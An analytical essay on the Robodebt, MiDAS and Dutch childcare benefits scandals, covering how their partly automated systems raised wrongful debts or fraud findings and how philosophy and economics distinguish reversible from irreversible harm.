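# Reversible administration and irreversible harm in automated welfare failures

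## The three welfare failures and how their systems made decisions

In Australia's Robodebt, the US state of Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, governments wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people on welfare benefits, using partly automated systems. Each government eventually stopped and cancelled many of the debts, but by then people had suffered losses that cancellation could not undo. Australia refunded more than A$700 million, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. The public inquiry into the scheme attributed at least three known suicides to the policy. Some people in Michigan had lost their homes, and Dutch authorities had removed children from their homes. How the wrong decisions came about partly explains why one failure can look reversible in a department's accounts and irreversible in the life of a person the department pursued. The three systems reached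 those decisions in quite different ways.

### Robodebt: a yearly income cut into equal slices

Australia pays income support through Centrelink, which the Department of Human Services then ran. The law bases each fortnight's payment on what the person earns in that fortnight, so someone who earns nothing for two weeks gets help for that period, whatever they earned earlier in the year. Recipients therefore reported their earnings every fortnight. Employers reported wages to the tax office, in figures that could cover a whole year.

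The department had compared the two sets of records since 2004. Richard Glenn described the older process in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), when he was acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The comparison found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000, because manual checks were too expensive to do more. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, used legal powers to get more specific pay figures from the employer. The department could raise a debt only after this investigation.

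Robodebt replaced most of those steps with income averaging, which inferred a person's earnings in each fortnight from their annual income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the method as attributing a twenty-sixth of the year's income to every fortnight.

Take a person who works from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight. Thirteen fortnights bring in A$26,000. The job ends, the person claims benefit from January to June, and in each of those thirteen fortnights truthfully reports no earnings. This person owes nothing. The tax office's record, though, has A$26,000 against the year, and averaging gives:

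A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

The A$1,000 figure is wrong for every fortnight of the year. It is too low for the half of the year when the person worked, but this doesn't matter because they drew no benefit then. For the other half, it is A$1,000 too high, and the system compares it with the zero income the person reported.

If B(y) is the benefit payable to someone who earns y in a fortnight, the alleged overpayment for that fortnight is B(reported income) minus B(averaged income), and the debt is the sum of those differences. In an invented example, the full benefit is A$500, the first A$100 of earnings does not reduce it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. For someone whose reported income is zero and whose averaged income is A$1,000, B(0) is A$500 and B(1,000) is A$50. The alleged overpayment is therefore A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over thirteen fortnights.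 The department could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee, bringing the demand to A$6,435.

The false debt in the example depends on a vague employment period on the employer's return as well as the assumption of steady pay. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints an overview by Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses. She explains that the department often averaged income over whatever employment period the employer had given, and that an employer did not have to give anything more precise than the financial year. If the employer in the example had written "July to December", the department would have divided the income by 13, giving A$2,000, and no income would have fallen in the benefit months.

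Averaging could also err in the recipient's favour. Glenn noted that it overstated some debts but gave other people a better result than their real earnings would have, as one would expect for someone who earned more than their average while on benefit. The method is reliably right only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and people who need income support are less likely than most to do so. Students are clearly at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as the expert who reported on averaging to the royal commission pointed out on Austaxpolicy. A student's summer wages and term-time benefit can therefore fall in the same tax year, and averaging then treats them as if they had overlapped.

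### Who had to disprove the debt

The recipient had to explain any mismatch between the income they had reported and the tax office's figure. Justice Murphy (2021) described the process in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved a first settlement for the scheme's victims. The system automatically sent the person a letter about the mismatch, asking them to confirm or update their income by a set date. If the person did not answer, or sent too little to explain the difference, the system assumed that their earlier reports were wrong and that they had earned the tax-office amount in equal fortnightly parts. It then sent a second letter, which stated the debt and mentioned the right to seek a review. If the person did not pay in time, the government could take the money from a tax refund or a bank account, or sue.

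Holmes's overview in the Tasmanian Times shows that the chance to reply was of little use to many people. The department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, while its own website advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out a telephone number for the compliance section to push people towards the website. The department sent letters to former recipients at whatever address it still held. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and Holmes concluded from this that officials could have expected automated averaging to affect most people.

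People could receive a debt whether or not they responded. Some logged on, saw the employer's name and the yearly total, recognised both as correct and clicked to confirm. Nobody had warned them that the department would then average the total across fortnights and raise a debt from it. The system treated their confirmation of the yearly total as confirmation that they had earned the average amount in every fortnight.

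The A$1,000 in the worked example therefore came from software working as officials had designed it. Holmes also found ordinary defects. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. She attributed some of the online system's difficulties to haste. Better programming would have fixed those defects without removing the averaging.

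Glenn came to a milder view in April 2017. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS [the department] at the time". That qualification matters because a department that holds only a yearly total can correctly calculate a debt of A$1,000 from it when the person owes nothing. Glenn added that incomplete information could affect the amount, and he spent much of his investigation on whether people could realistically supply what was missing. His conclusion is also less reliable now, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It found that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. Glenn remains a good source for the scheme's stages and volumes, but the later court judgments are a better guide to whether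 the debts were right or lawful.

### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a finding of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in the form discussed here, from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency adopted it under financial pressure. Carr recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 crisis and that by 2010 the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion. The state's auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired private technology firms to build a system that would check eligibility and catch fraud.

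MiDAS compared what a claimant had reported with other records, such as an employer's. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply, or gave an answer that the system's rules counted against them, MiDAS could enter a finding of fraud without any official reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the sum in question, on top of repayment, so an alleged overpayment of US$1,000 could become a demand for US$5,000. The agency also ran the system on earlier claims, so a questionnaire could concern benefits a person had stopped drawing long before, when they had little reason to watch for mail from the agency.

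Inferring fraud from a mismatch is a bigger leap than any in Robodebt's arithmetic. When two records disagree, at least one of them is wrong, or they measure different things. The employer, the claimant or whoever entered the data may have made the mistake. Fraud requires that the claimant meant to deceive, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire is much evidence of that. Carr reports that when people began to contest the findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to back the accusations.

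Robodebt made a smaller leap of the same kind. As Holmes pointed out, its 10 per cent penalty presupposed that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. The department inferred this breach from a debt it had itself inferred by averaging income.

Carr reports that MiDAS wrongly accused approximately 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, with an error rate that reached 93 per cent. That rate is the share of fraud findings that did not stand, among those that the system made without human involvement and the agency later re-examined. People often misquote it as the error rate for everything MiDAS did. It does not measure how often MiDAS erred on ordinary claims that it never flagged, or how many real frauds it missed. The 40,000 are already the wrongly accused, so multiplying that number by the rate would be a mistake. Carr took the rate from a *Detroit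 Free Press* article of January 2017, whose headline warned that false fraud cases might reach 50,000, so the count was not yet settled when the percentage began to circulate.

### The Dutch scandal: a small error and the whole benefit

The Dutch case began in 2005, when the government introduced a childcare benefit that made parents responsible for supplying correct data, a duty previously held by childcare organisations. The benefit helped parents pay for care while they worked or studied, and the tax authority's benefits office administered it. Some parents still left the forms to the childcare organisation or childminder, but they were now responsible for any mistakes. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, describes what followed. The independent commission examined the scandal and the authorities' removal of children from affected families.

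Years of political attention to benefit fraud led to two laws, which took effect in January 2013 and January 2014. Enforcement became stricter over the same period. Officials came to treat even small administrative errors by parents or childcare providers as proof of fraud, and they gave parents no chance to defend themselves. The tax authority stopped the benefits of thousands of parents and demanded back what it had already paid. Parents and advocacy groups protested at the time, but the government did not act on their warnings.

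The damage came from demands that were far larger than the mistakes behind them. Under the full clawback, an error in a small part of a claim could cost a parent the entire benefit. In a hypothetical case, a miscalculated contribution leads to a parent receiving €10,000 in a year instead of €9,800. A proportionate correction would recover €200, but full clawback recovers all €10,000, fifty times as much, from a household that has already spent the money on childcare. Robodebt's A$1,000 figure was false, whereas here the tax authority could have every fact right, including the €200 overpayment, and still ruin the family.

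The fraud label made matters worse because it changed how officials saw the parent. Someone who owes money because of a mistake on a form is an ordinary debtor, but once the tax authority had marked that person as a fraudster, the demand for money looked deserved to other people. The commission heard from parents who were so ashamed of being seen as fraudsters that their children did not know where the family's debts had come from.

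Risk-selection software, used mainly at the start of the process, scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong, and these scores helped determine which parents faced scrutiny. Officials then examined the file, demanded the documents, stopped the payments and applied the clawback, so a high score did not itself create a debt.

### How much of this was automation

Much of the harm came from officials applying harsh rules. The clearest example is the Dutch case, which was only partly a failure of automation. A different selection tool would have led the tax authority to pursue different parents, who would have faced the same clawback.

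Robodebt is close to a natural test of the question, because staff ran the scheme by hand before the software was ready. Glenn reported that the department began manually applying the approach planned for the online system on 1 July 2015. Staff dealt with 100,000 mismatches in that phase. A limited online release of 1,000 cases followed in July 2016, and the fully automated version in September 2016. According to Holmes, staff in the manual phase also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a person did not respond. The central error therefore predated full automation by more than a year.

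The software changed the volume of cases. The department expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, nearly forty times the roughly 20,000 a year under the older process. The expense of investigations had unintentionally protected people under that process. A department that could afford only 20,000 cases had to pick the ones most likely to be real overpayments, and an officer had to look at each. Once a case cost almost nothing to open, the department no longer had to choose, and it went back through years of mismatches that staff had previously left alone.

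Human review helps only if the rules let the reviewer reach a different answer. In Michigan, a reviewer could plausibly have prevented the failure, at least in cases where the only ground for a fraud finding was an unanswered questionnaire. An Australian compliance officer working under the old rules would probably have caught the error in the worked example above with one call to the employer. In the Netherlands, officials did handle the files, but the clawbacks still went ahead.

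People also had information that should have stopped Robodebt early. In late 2014, before Cabinet approved the scheme, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. Murphy noted that by the end of May 2017 the tribunal that hears welfare appeals had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government carried on. Ministers and public servants made these choices, and no feature of the software explains them.

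### The scale of each scheme

Published figures measure different things, and those for Robodebt differ by hundreds of thousands. The most useful ones come from the courts. Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against approximately 433,000 people and had recovered approximately A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, used the same numbers five years later. On average, the government claimed about A$4,070 per person and took about A$1,970 from each person who paid. Close to nine in ten people with an unlawful debt paid at least some of it.

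Larger totals usually count something broader. The class action covered about 648,000 people, but roughly 202,000 of them had debts that were not based on averaging, because the department had calculated them largely from payslips, bank statements and other information those people had supplied. A statement on the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the figure as "more than 500,000 victims" without explaining how they were counted. The figure of 866,857 in the original plans is the number of instances of possible overpayment over three financial years, and one person could account for several. Another figure covers people who were sent debt notices under the online system. There were 126,571 of them in the calendar year 2016, about 8 per cent of everyone who got a debt notice from the department that year.

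The 433,000 figure counts the people against whom the government asserted a debt without a proper legal basis. Some of them may have been overpaid, and the government argued in court that certain recipients did owe money. Many of the unlawful debts were also false, as in the A$26,000 example, but the A$1.763 billion is the total of unlawful debts, and nobody has established how much of it was false.

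The dates vary for similar reasons. Both judges date the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019, and the table uses their dates. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, guidance from Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, starts with a pilot in early 2015 and lists four successive names for the process up to late 2019. The BBC dates the scheme from 2016, when the online version opened, and the government's statement puts its end in 2020.

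| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | Benefit introduced in 2005; stricter fraud laws from January 2013 and January 2014 |
| People affected | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts based on averaging, by Murphy's count | About 40,000 people wrongly accused of fraud, by Carr's count | Thousands of parents who lost the benefit and had to repay it, according to the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen |
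| Sums claimed | At least A$1.763 billion in total, of which the government recovered about A$751 million | For each person, the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that sum | For each parent, benefit already received, which could mean all of it |
| Degree of automation | Staff applied the method by hand at first; from September 2016 software matched, averaged and raised debts | Software could make the fraud finding with no official reviewing it | Software helped select cases; officials stopped and reclaimed the benefit |

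The people in the three columns are not directly comparable. An Australian in the first might have owed only a few hundred dollars. A Michigan claimant in the second had a finding of fraud against them, and a Dutch parent in the third could have to repay years of childcare costs. The Dutch number is the least precise of the three, and the demands on individual Dutch households were probably among the heaviest.

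## What it means for a decision, a system or a harm to be reversible

Saying that a government "reversed" an automated welfare scheme may mean that it stopped the system, cancelled the debts, or put people back where they would have been without the scheme. Each claim needs its own evidence, because stopping Robodebt and MiDAS did not in itself cancel the false debts already issued or return any house that someone had sold to pay one.

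### Stopping a system, cancelling a decision, restoring a person

System reversal means withdrawing an automated system's authority to make further decisions. Decision reversal means cancelling an individual decision and its legal effects, for instance by setting a debt to zero. Restoration means putting the affected person in the position they would have been in without the wrong decision.

| | What changes back | Who can do it | What counts as success |
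|---|---|---|---|
| System reversal | The system's authority to decide | The agency that runs the system, its minister, or a court or parliament with power over them | The system makes no further decisions |
| Decision reversal | One decision and its legal effects | The agency, a tribunal or court, or parliament by passing a law | The person no longer owes the debt, and nobody may collect it |
| Restoration | The person's position | It depends on the loss: the agency, a third party such as a house's new owner, or nobody | The person is where they would have been without the wrong decision |

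Reversing a system affects only future decisions. It ends the exposure period, the time from the system's first wrongful decision to its last, which for Robodebt was a little over four years. Stopping a system doesn't necessarily end the practice that caused the harm. After completely withdrawing the software's authority, the department could in principle have gone back to averaging incomes by hand and kept issuing false debts, though probably far fewer.

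A tribunal can cancel a decision while the system that made it is still running. The Australian tribunal's early rulings against averaging did not stop the department from using it. Cancelling a debt reduces it to zero, but whether the person can recover past payments depends on how far back the cancellation reaches. If an agency cancels a debt only from today, it keeps what it collected last year. If the decision never had legal force, the agency had no right to that money, and the person can normally claim it back.

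Restoring someone means putting them in the position they would have been in without the harm, which is a higher standard than returning them to their earlier position. Suppose a woman sells her car to pay a false debt and then has to turn down a job in the next town because she can't get there. A year later the agency buys her an identical car. She has everything she had before the debt, but without it she would also have had a year's wages and experience. Restoration is therefore hard to verify as well as achieve, because nobody can observe how that year would have gone if she had taken the job.

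A distinction from the philosophy of causation helps explain why success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the next. *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation* separates causal relationships that are reversible from those that are not. A lamp goes out when the current is switched off, but a house set on fire by a match keeps burning after the match goes out. The obligation to pay a debt is like the lamp's light, because it lasts only as long as the decision behind it. The decision itself outlasts its cause, since once issued it stands in law whether or not the system that issued it still exists. The effect of a forced sale also persists, because the buyer normally keeps the house even if the debt turns out to have been false.

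Fully restoring a person requires reversing the decision that harmed them, since someone who still owes a false debt is worse off than they would have been without it. It does not strictly require reversing the system, although a system that is still running could send the same person another false debt the following week.

Doctors have had a similar argument about deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to the brain. The treatment is common for Parkinson's disease and experimental for severe psychiatric illness. Its supporters call it reversible because doctors can switch the current off, whereas the alternative surgery deliberately destroys brain tissue. Critics reply that switching it off does not undo everything. Inserting the electrodes can scar the brain, and some patients who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years kept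 its benefits after it stopped, which an earlier study had not seen in patients after six months. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) accepts that the treatment as a whole is not fully reversible, but argues that many of its important effects, good and bad, depend on the current in the short term and stop when it is switched off.

The same narrowing works for welfare systems. New false debts depend on the system's continued operation, and existing debts and their consequences do not.

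Pugh also distinguishes changes that are merely temporary from those that somebody can control, and he calls only the second kind reversible in the "full-blooded" sense. A cold is temporary, but the patient has little control over when it ends. Pugh values control mainly for the sake of autonomy, because a patient who can stop a treatment can keep making decisions about it. In the welfare cases, debts were reversible in this sense for the department, which could cancel them whenever it chose, but not for the debtors, who could only object and wait.

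### Accounts of irreversibility in philosophy and economics

Environmental policy has produced much of the careful work on irreversibility, because a mistake there can destroy a species or a glacier. Yet Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of "irreversibility", "reversibility" or both, and found that 74.7 per cent gave no explicit definition.

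In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversibility". For each sense, he asks what kinds of thing it applies to and whether it only describes them or also evaluates them. An argument goes wrong if it establishes irreversibility in one sense but draws a conclusion that depends on another.

In thermodynamics, "irreversible" is a purely descriptive term. Buhr and colleagues explain that physicists connect irreversibility with entropy, and that it is normal at the scale of everyday objects. A bank transfer and a death are both irreversible in this sense, which does not make either of them worse. Buhr and colleagues also argue that irreversibility has become a "thick" concept in environmental research, the philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. People usually speak of irreversible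 harm in this thick sense, so they need evidence that nobody can undo the change and a reason for thinking it bad.

Medicine has had to be precise about irreversibility because doctors who take organs from the dead need to know when a patient has died. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* sets out a distinction by the neurologist James Bernat. A loss of function is irreversible if no known technology can restore it. It is permanent if the function will not come back, perhaps because doctors have decided not to attempt resuscitation. All irreversible losses are therefore permanent, but some permanent losses could have been reversed. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* quotes such a case from the philosopher Don Marquis, in which a man's heart stops and the physician beside him, who could have revived him, refuses because the man is a rival.

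This distinction matters for judging governments. Suppose an agency could afford to buy back a family's house and the new owner is willing to sell, but the agency declines. The family's loss may well be permanent, but calling it irreversible would understate the agency's responsibility by implying that it could not buy the house back.

In the economic sense, an investment is irreversible to the extent that the investor cannot recover its cost. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the examples of advertising and office equipment that resells for much less than it cost. A bank deposit is reversible because the owner can withdraw the money. A refund can reverse a financial loss almost perfectly, which is one reason a finance department may think the harm is easier to undo than the people who received the debts do.

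Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system", which covers more than money. The system could be a forest, or a household that has to pay its rent and feed its children, as well as a piece of software. Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end.

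The degree of reversibility depends on three variables. The first is how long the effects last. The second is the revoking cost, or what it takes to undo the action, which can change over time. Mielniczuk and Pi (2016) use a similar idea in *Reversal Costs*, the cost of undoing a decision, and argue that it figures in the background of all decision-making. The third is substitutability, or whether something else would do instead. For Verbruggen, this depends on how much weight goes to the thing's strict identity and how much to its function. Only function matters for money, since a refund doesn't have to be paid in the same banknotes, while for a child almost all the weight is on identity.

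The weights make the definition flexible, but they also give considerable discretion to whoever sets them. An agency that has taken a house and wants to close the case has an interest in counting only bedrooms and market value, while the family may give far more weight to that particular house. Verbruggen's framework shows where they disagree, but it is less clear whether it could resolve the disagreement. He accepts that cost–benefit analysis is useful for simpler decisions but works poorly for highly complex ones, where the trade-offs are not about money.

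Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two concerns, and that these call for different responses. One is the loss of options. He takes this idea from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined an authority deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. Logging cannot be undone, but an authority that waits can still log later, when it knows more about what the forest is worth. Waiting therefore has an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. According to Fisher, a reversible alternative has this value when the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the other choices is irreversible.

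An agency faces this kind of choice when someone disputes a debt. It does not yet know whether the debt is right, it should learn more from a review, and taking the money at once may cause a loss that a refund cannot repair. Collection before review means recovering an alleged debt while the person can still challenge it or is challenging it. An agency that does this gives up the chance to learn more about whether the debt is right before it risks causing that loss.

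Sunstein's other concern is the loss of something that money cannot match. People who call the extinction of a species irreversible mean that the species was unique and that they never valued it in the way they value money, not only that the loss would be expensive to put right. Sunstein notes that irreplaceable things still have finite value, since people will pay only so much to protect a beach or visit a friend. He also admits that this conception is difficult to put into practice because it gives regulators no guidance on what to do. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, discusses both conceptions again in relation to public health, medical practice and the environment.

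The concern about options best fits an agency trying to reverse a system, because a government that keeps trained staff and paper procedures can still take a function back from software. The concern about uniqueness is a better fit when the question is whether a person's loss can be restored. A family that has lost its home of thirty years is more likely to miss that particular home than the options it provided.

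However, losing something unique is not always irreversible. Thieves may steal a painting that has no equal, and the police may return it undamaged a week later. Money spent on a failed advertising campaign is not unique, but it is still gone. An account of irreversible harm has to show both that the lost thing mattered in a way no substitute could satisfy and that nobody can bring it back.

### If time only runs forward, is every harm irreversible?

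An obvious objection is that time runs in one direction, so in a sense every loss is irreversible. Sunstein gives some everyday examples. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never get the afternoon back. A couple who holiday in Greece in July cannot go back and spend that July somewhere else. Someone whose refund arrives after a month still went without the money for that month. If even these losses count as irreversible, the word no longer seems to distinguish some losses from others.

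The objection proves that nobody can reverse an event in every respect. But people who call an event reversible normally mean only that some particular thing can go back to how it was, or to how it would have been. Sunstein similarly says that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one characterises it. Pugh sets the objection aside by asking only about the future. A patient can never change the fact of having had an operation, but it makes sense to ask whether its effects can change from now on. *Irreversible Loss* (2022), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics*, also replies to the objection, and gives the wish to keep options open as one of three reasons for avoiding some irreversible losses.

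But a definition of reversibility should not ignore all facts about the past, because lost time is sometimes the harm itself. Pugh makes this point when he notes that a year of treatment may have given a patient a better year. A useful definition has to count some past facts and exclude the trivial ones.

A definition with four conditions can do this. Choose a respect r in which to compare the person's position, such as their savings. Let A(r, t) be their actual position in that respect at time t, and let C(r, t) be the position they would have held without the wrong decision. Their shortfall is then:

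L(r, t) = C(r, t) − A(r, t)

The loss is reversible in respect r if someone can bring L to zero, and keep it there, at a cost of no more than K and within a time T of the loss. Irreversible harm is a serious loss that no later action can reverse in the respect that matters to the person. "Serious" means at or above some threshold S, and "no later action" means no action within the limits K and T.

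The respect, the cost limit, the time limit and the threshold of seriousness each affect what counts as reversible, as removing them one at a time shows.

A definition of reversibility has to state in what respect something can be reversed. If every respect counts, nothing is reversible, since even an afternoon spent playing tennis can't be recovered. If any single respect is enough, even a harm that ended in death would count as reversible, because the agency could still correct the balance of the dead person's bank account.

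The cost limit excludes reversals that are possible in principle but too expensive to carry out. Sunstein suggests that there may be no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible, only a continuum of cost. Without a limit, almost every loss short of death would then count as reversible, since someone who had lost a house might get it back by paying the new owner enough to leave. It also matters who has to pay. In the earlier worked example, the department demanded A$6,435 from someone who owed nothing. If a lawyer would charge A$8,000 to get that debt cancelled, that person cannot sensibly reverse it, while the department could do so for the cost of a few minutes' work. Buhr and colleagues quote the ecologists James Miller and Brandon Bestelmeyer, who similarly observe that reversibility often depends on costs and public support.

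Without a time limit, a refund that arrives forty years late counts as a reversal, even if the person has died poor. Climate scientists have had to choose a limit explicitly. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Under its fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change did. The sixth report instead compares the time natural recovery takes with "the time scale of interest".

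The later wording suits human losses better. Suppose a family loses its home a month after a demand and returns to it two years later. The recovery took 24 times as long as the loss, so the loss would count as irreversible under a test modelled on the older definition, which seems wrong when the family is back in its own house. Under a test modelled on the newer definition, the answer would depend on how long two years is for the people concerned. It may be an unhappy interruption for a couple with a thirty-year mortgage, but their three-year-old has spent most of their life so far out of the home.

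The definition needs a threshold of seriousness, because without one it would treat an afternoon lost on the phone to Centrelink as irreversible harm. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. Pugh compares the scar from minor surgery with the loss of a limb, which is just as permanent but far worse. According to Sunstein, when someone asks an American court for an order to stop an action before trial, the likely harm must similarly be serious as well as irreparable.

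The threshold should depend on how a loss affects the particular person, because A$200 is a week's food for some people and only a nuisance for others.

Someone could still choose K, T and S to get the verdict they prefer. The definition cannot prevent this, but it makes the choice visible, because an official who calls a scheme reversible would have to say in what respect, at what cost to whom and after how long.

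### Four invented cases

In a hypothetical case, an agency takes A$1,000 from a woman for a false debt. A month later it cancels the debt and returns the money with A$5 in interest, at a rate of 6 per cent a year. The agency has reversed its decision, and if she would otherwise have kept the money in a savings account at that rate, her balance is exactly what it would have been. She has also had an annoying month, but most people would consider that too minor to count as irreversible harm.

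Now suppose the A$1,000 was her rent. She pays late, and her landlord ends the lease. The agency still cancels the debt and sends her A$1,005, so its accounts look the same as in the first case. Judged by her bank balance alone, she is back where she would have been, but she has still lost her home. She may be able to find a similar flat, so the harm is not necessarily irreversible, but the refund alone does not reverse it.

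A couple in Michigan sells a house to pay a penalty they did not owe. Two years later, the state buys them another of the same size and value on the same street. If the first house was an investment, they have lost little except two years' rent, which the state can also pay. If they raised their children there, the new house gives them somewhere to live but does not replace the home they lost.

How the loss is described also changes the price of reversing it. Suppose an equal house costs US$300,000, the new owner of the original wants US$450,000 for it, and the state will spend up to US$350,000. The loss is reversible within that budget if an equal house will do, but not if only the original will. If the new owner demolishes the original, no budget is large enough to recover it. These are examples of Verbruggen's revoking costs, which depend on what counts as a substitute and can rise while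 the state decides.

A couple could push this too far by insisting on the same curtains. One way to decide how detailed the description should be is to ask what they would have accepted beforehand. If they would have regarded the sale followed by the replacement as no worse than keeping the house, the replacement restores their position. If they would have agreed only for an extra US$50,000, the replacement left something out. The money would be compensation, which is something of value given for a loss that is not itself undone. Sunstein's remarks about friends and beaches imply that the couple's willingness to name a price does not make the houses equivalent.

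If the authorities take a four-year-old girl from her parents and return her at eight, after a court cancels the order, the original position is restored in the sense that she lives with her parents again. This compares the family with its own past. Without the wrong decision, though, she would also have spent those four years at home.

The shortfall formula gives a different result for each respect. If r is where the child lives, L returns to zero on the day she comes back. If r is the number of years she has lived with her parents since she turned four, then on that day C is 4, A is 0 and L is 4. C and A will each grow by one every year from then on, so L will stay at 4 whatever anyone does later.

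The same arithmetic applies to the tennis afternoon, so the two cases differ in what the time contained. Jones can play or work on another afternoon and lose very little, but parents cannot spend their daughter's fifth year with her when she is nine, and nearly all parents would say that year mattered. The finer description is therefore the right one here, and under it the harm is irreversible. Other parts of the loss may be reversible, because the girl and her parents might rebuild much of their relationship, though whether they do is an empirical question.

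Returning her may also harm her, because if she has grown close to her foster parents, the move breaks those ties. Sunstein warns that a decision can bring irreversible losses whichever way it goes, and this can also be true of a decision meant to repair an earlier one. By the time the authorities discover their mistake, every option they have left may harm someone.

A man dies because of a false debt, and the agency later cancels the debt and refunds his estate. The agency has fully reversed its decision, but it has not restored the earlier state under any description that includes him, however little detail it contains, because he was alive then and is dead now. In the other three cases, one can argue about how much detail the description should include.

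Philosophers argue about whether death is irreversible by definition. In *The reversibility of death*, Cole finds the condition of irreversibility ambiguous in medical definitions and denies that it is part of the ordinary concept of death. Bernat's distinction between irreversible and permanent loss matters in organ donation because doctors have to decide when a stopped heart counts as a death. An agency that reviews a debt weeks or years later acts far too late for the distinction to matter. Money may help a dead person's relatives, who have losses of their own, but it does not restore the person.

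## The argument that these systems proved reversible

Governments got out of all three schemes. Australia stopped raising debts by averaging, Michigan stopped letting software find people guilty of fraud, and Dutch officials stopped reclaiming a whole benefit over a small mistake. This is some evidence for a general claim about delegation, which means handing a function that officials performed to an automated system or an AI. The claim is that governments can take such functions back. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

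1. In each case the government withdrew the automated system's authority to decide.
2. It cancelled the wrong decisions.
3. Ordinary institutions brought this about: courts, parliaments, ombudsmen and the press.
4. The three cases are a fair guide to other delegated functions.

The argument is stronger because the conditions were unfavourable to reversal. The schemes were large, the agencies expected to recover money from them, and many of the people they pursued could not have afforded a lawyer. If governments could withdraw these schemes, they should find it easier to withdraw a system that nobody has much reason to defend.

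That these systems proved reversible is more a conclusion readers could easily draw from the outcomes than a position anyone has defended at length, but parts of the argument appear in print. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which argues for rights of access to evidence about algorithms, lists challenges to automated benefit systems and codes the outcome for Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal as "Achieved". The notes beside those entries mention a royal commission, a US$20 million settlement and a government's resignation. These events matter, but none of them stopped a system or set a debt to zero.

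Some governments apparently rely on a simpler version of this argument. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group, complaining that governments resist reform by "claiming that standard appeals are enough to correct any errors". This account comes from a critic, so it may leave out better reasons for holding the view.

### How each system stopped

Michigan took the shortest route to reversal. The Unemployment Insurance Agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after they began. Claimants, the United Auto Workers union and a legal centre had sued in federal court that April, seeking changes in practice but not damages. The two sides settled in February 2017. According to the Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017), the state official in charge said the agreement codified practices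 the agency had adopted after August 2015. If she was right, the agency itself ended the software's authority to find fraud while the lawsuit was pending, before the settlement required it.

This timing is a problem for the most direct objection to the reversibility argument. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compares six American systems and argues that they shift easily towards controlling claimants and shift back only under heavy outside pressure. MiDAS is his main evidence. He writes that starting it took one administrative decision, while reversing it took nine years and US$20 million. His chronology consists of the 2017 settlement, changes to state law the same year, a 2022 ruling by the Michigan Supreme Court that claimants could seek damages, and a compensation settlement in 2024. The automatic findings had ended before all four events,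 and it was compensation that took until 2024.

Dedyaev had also said in advance that a reversal through ordinary management, at a cost similar to that of the original change, would count against his argument. The August 2015 stop comes fairly close, although an agency facing a federal lawsuit is hardly under ordinary management. His argument holds up better when applied to consequences, because switching off MiDAS was quick but dealing with its effects took most of a decade.

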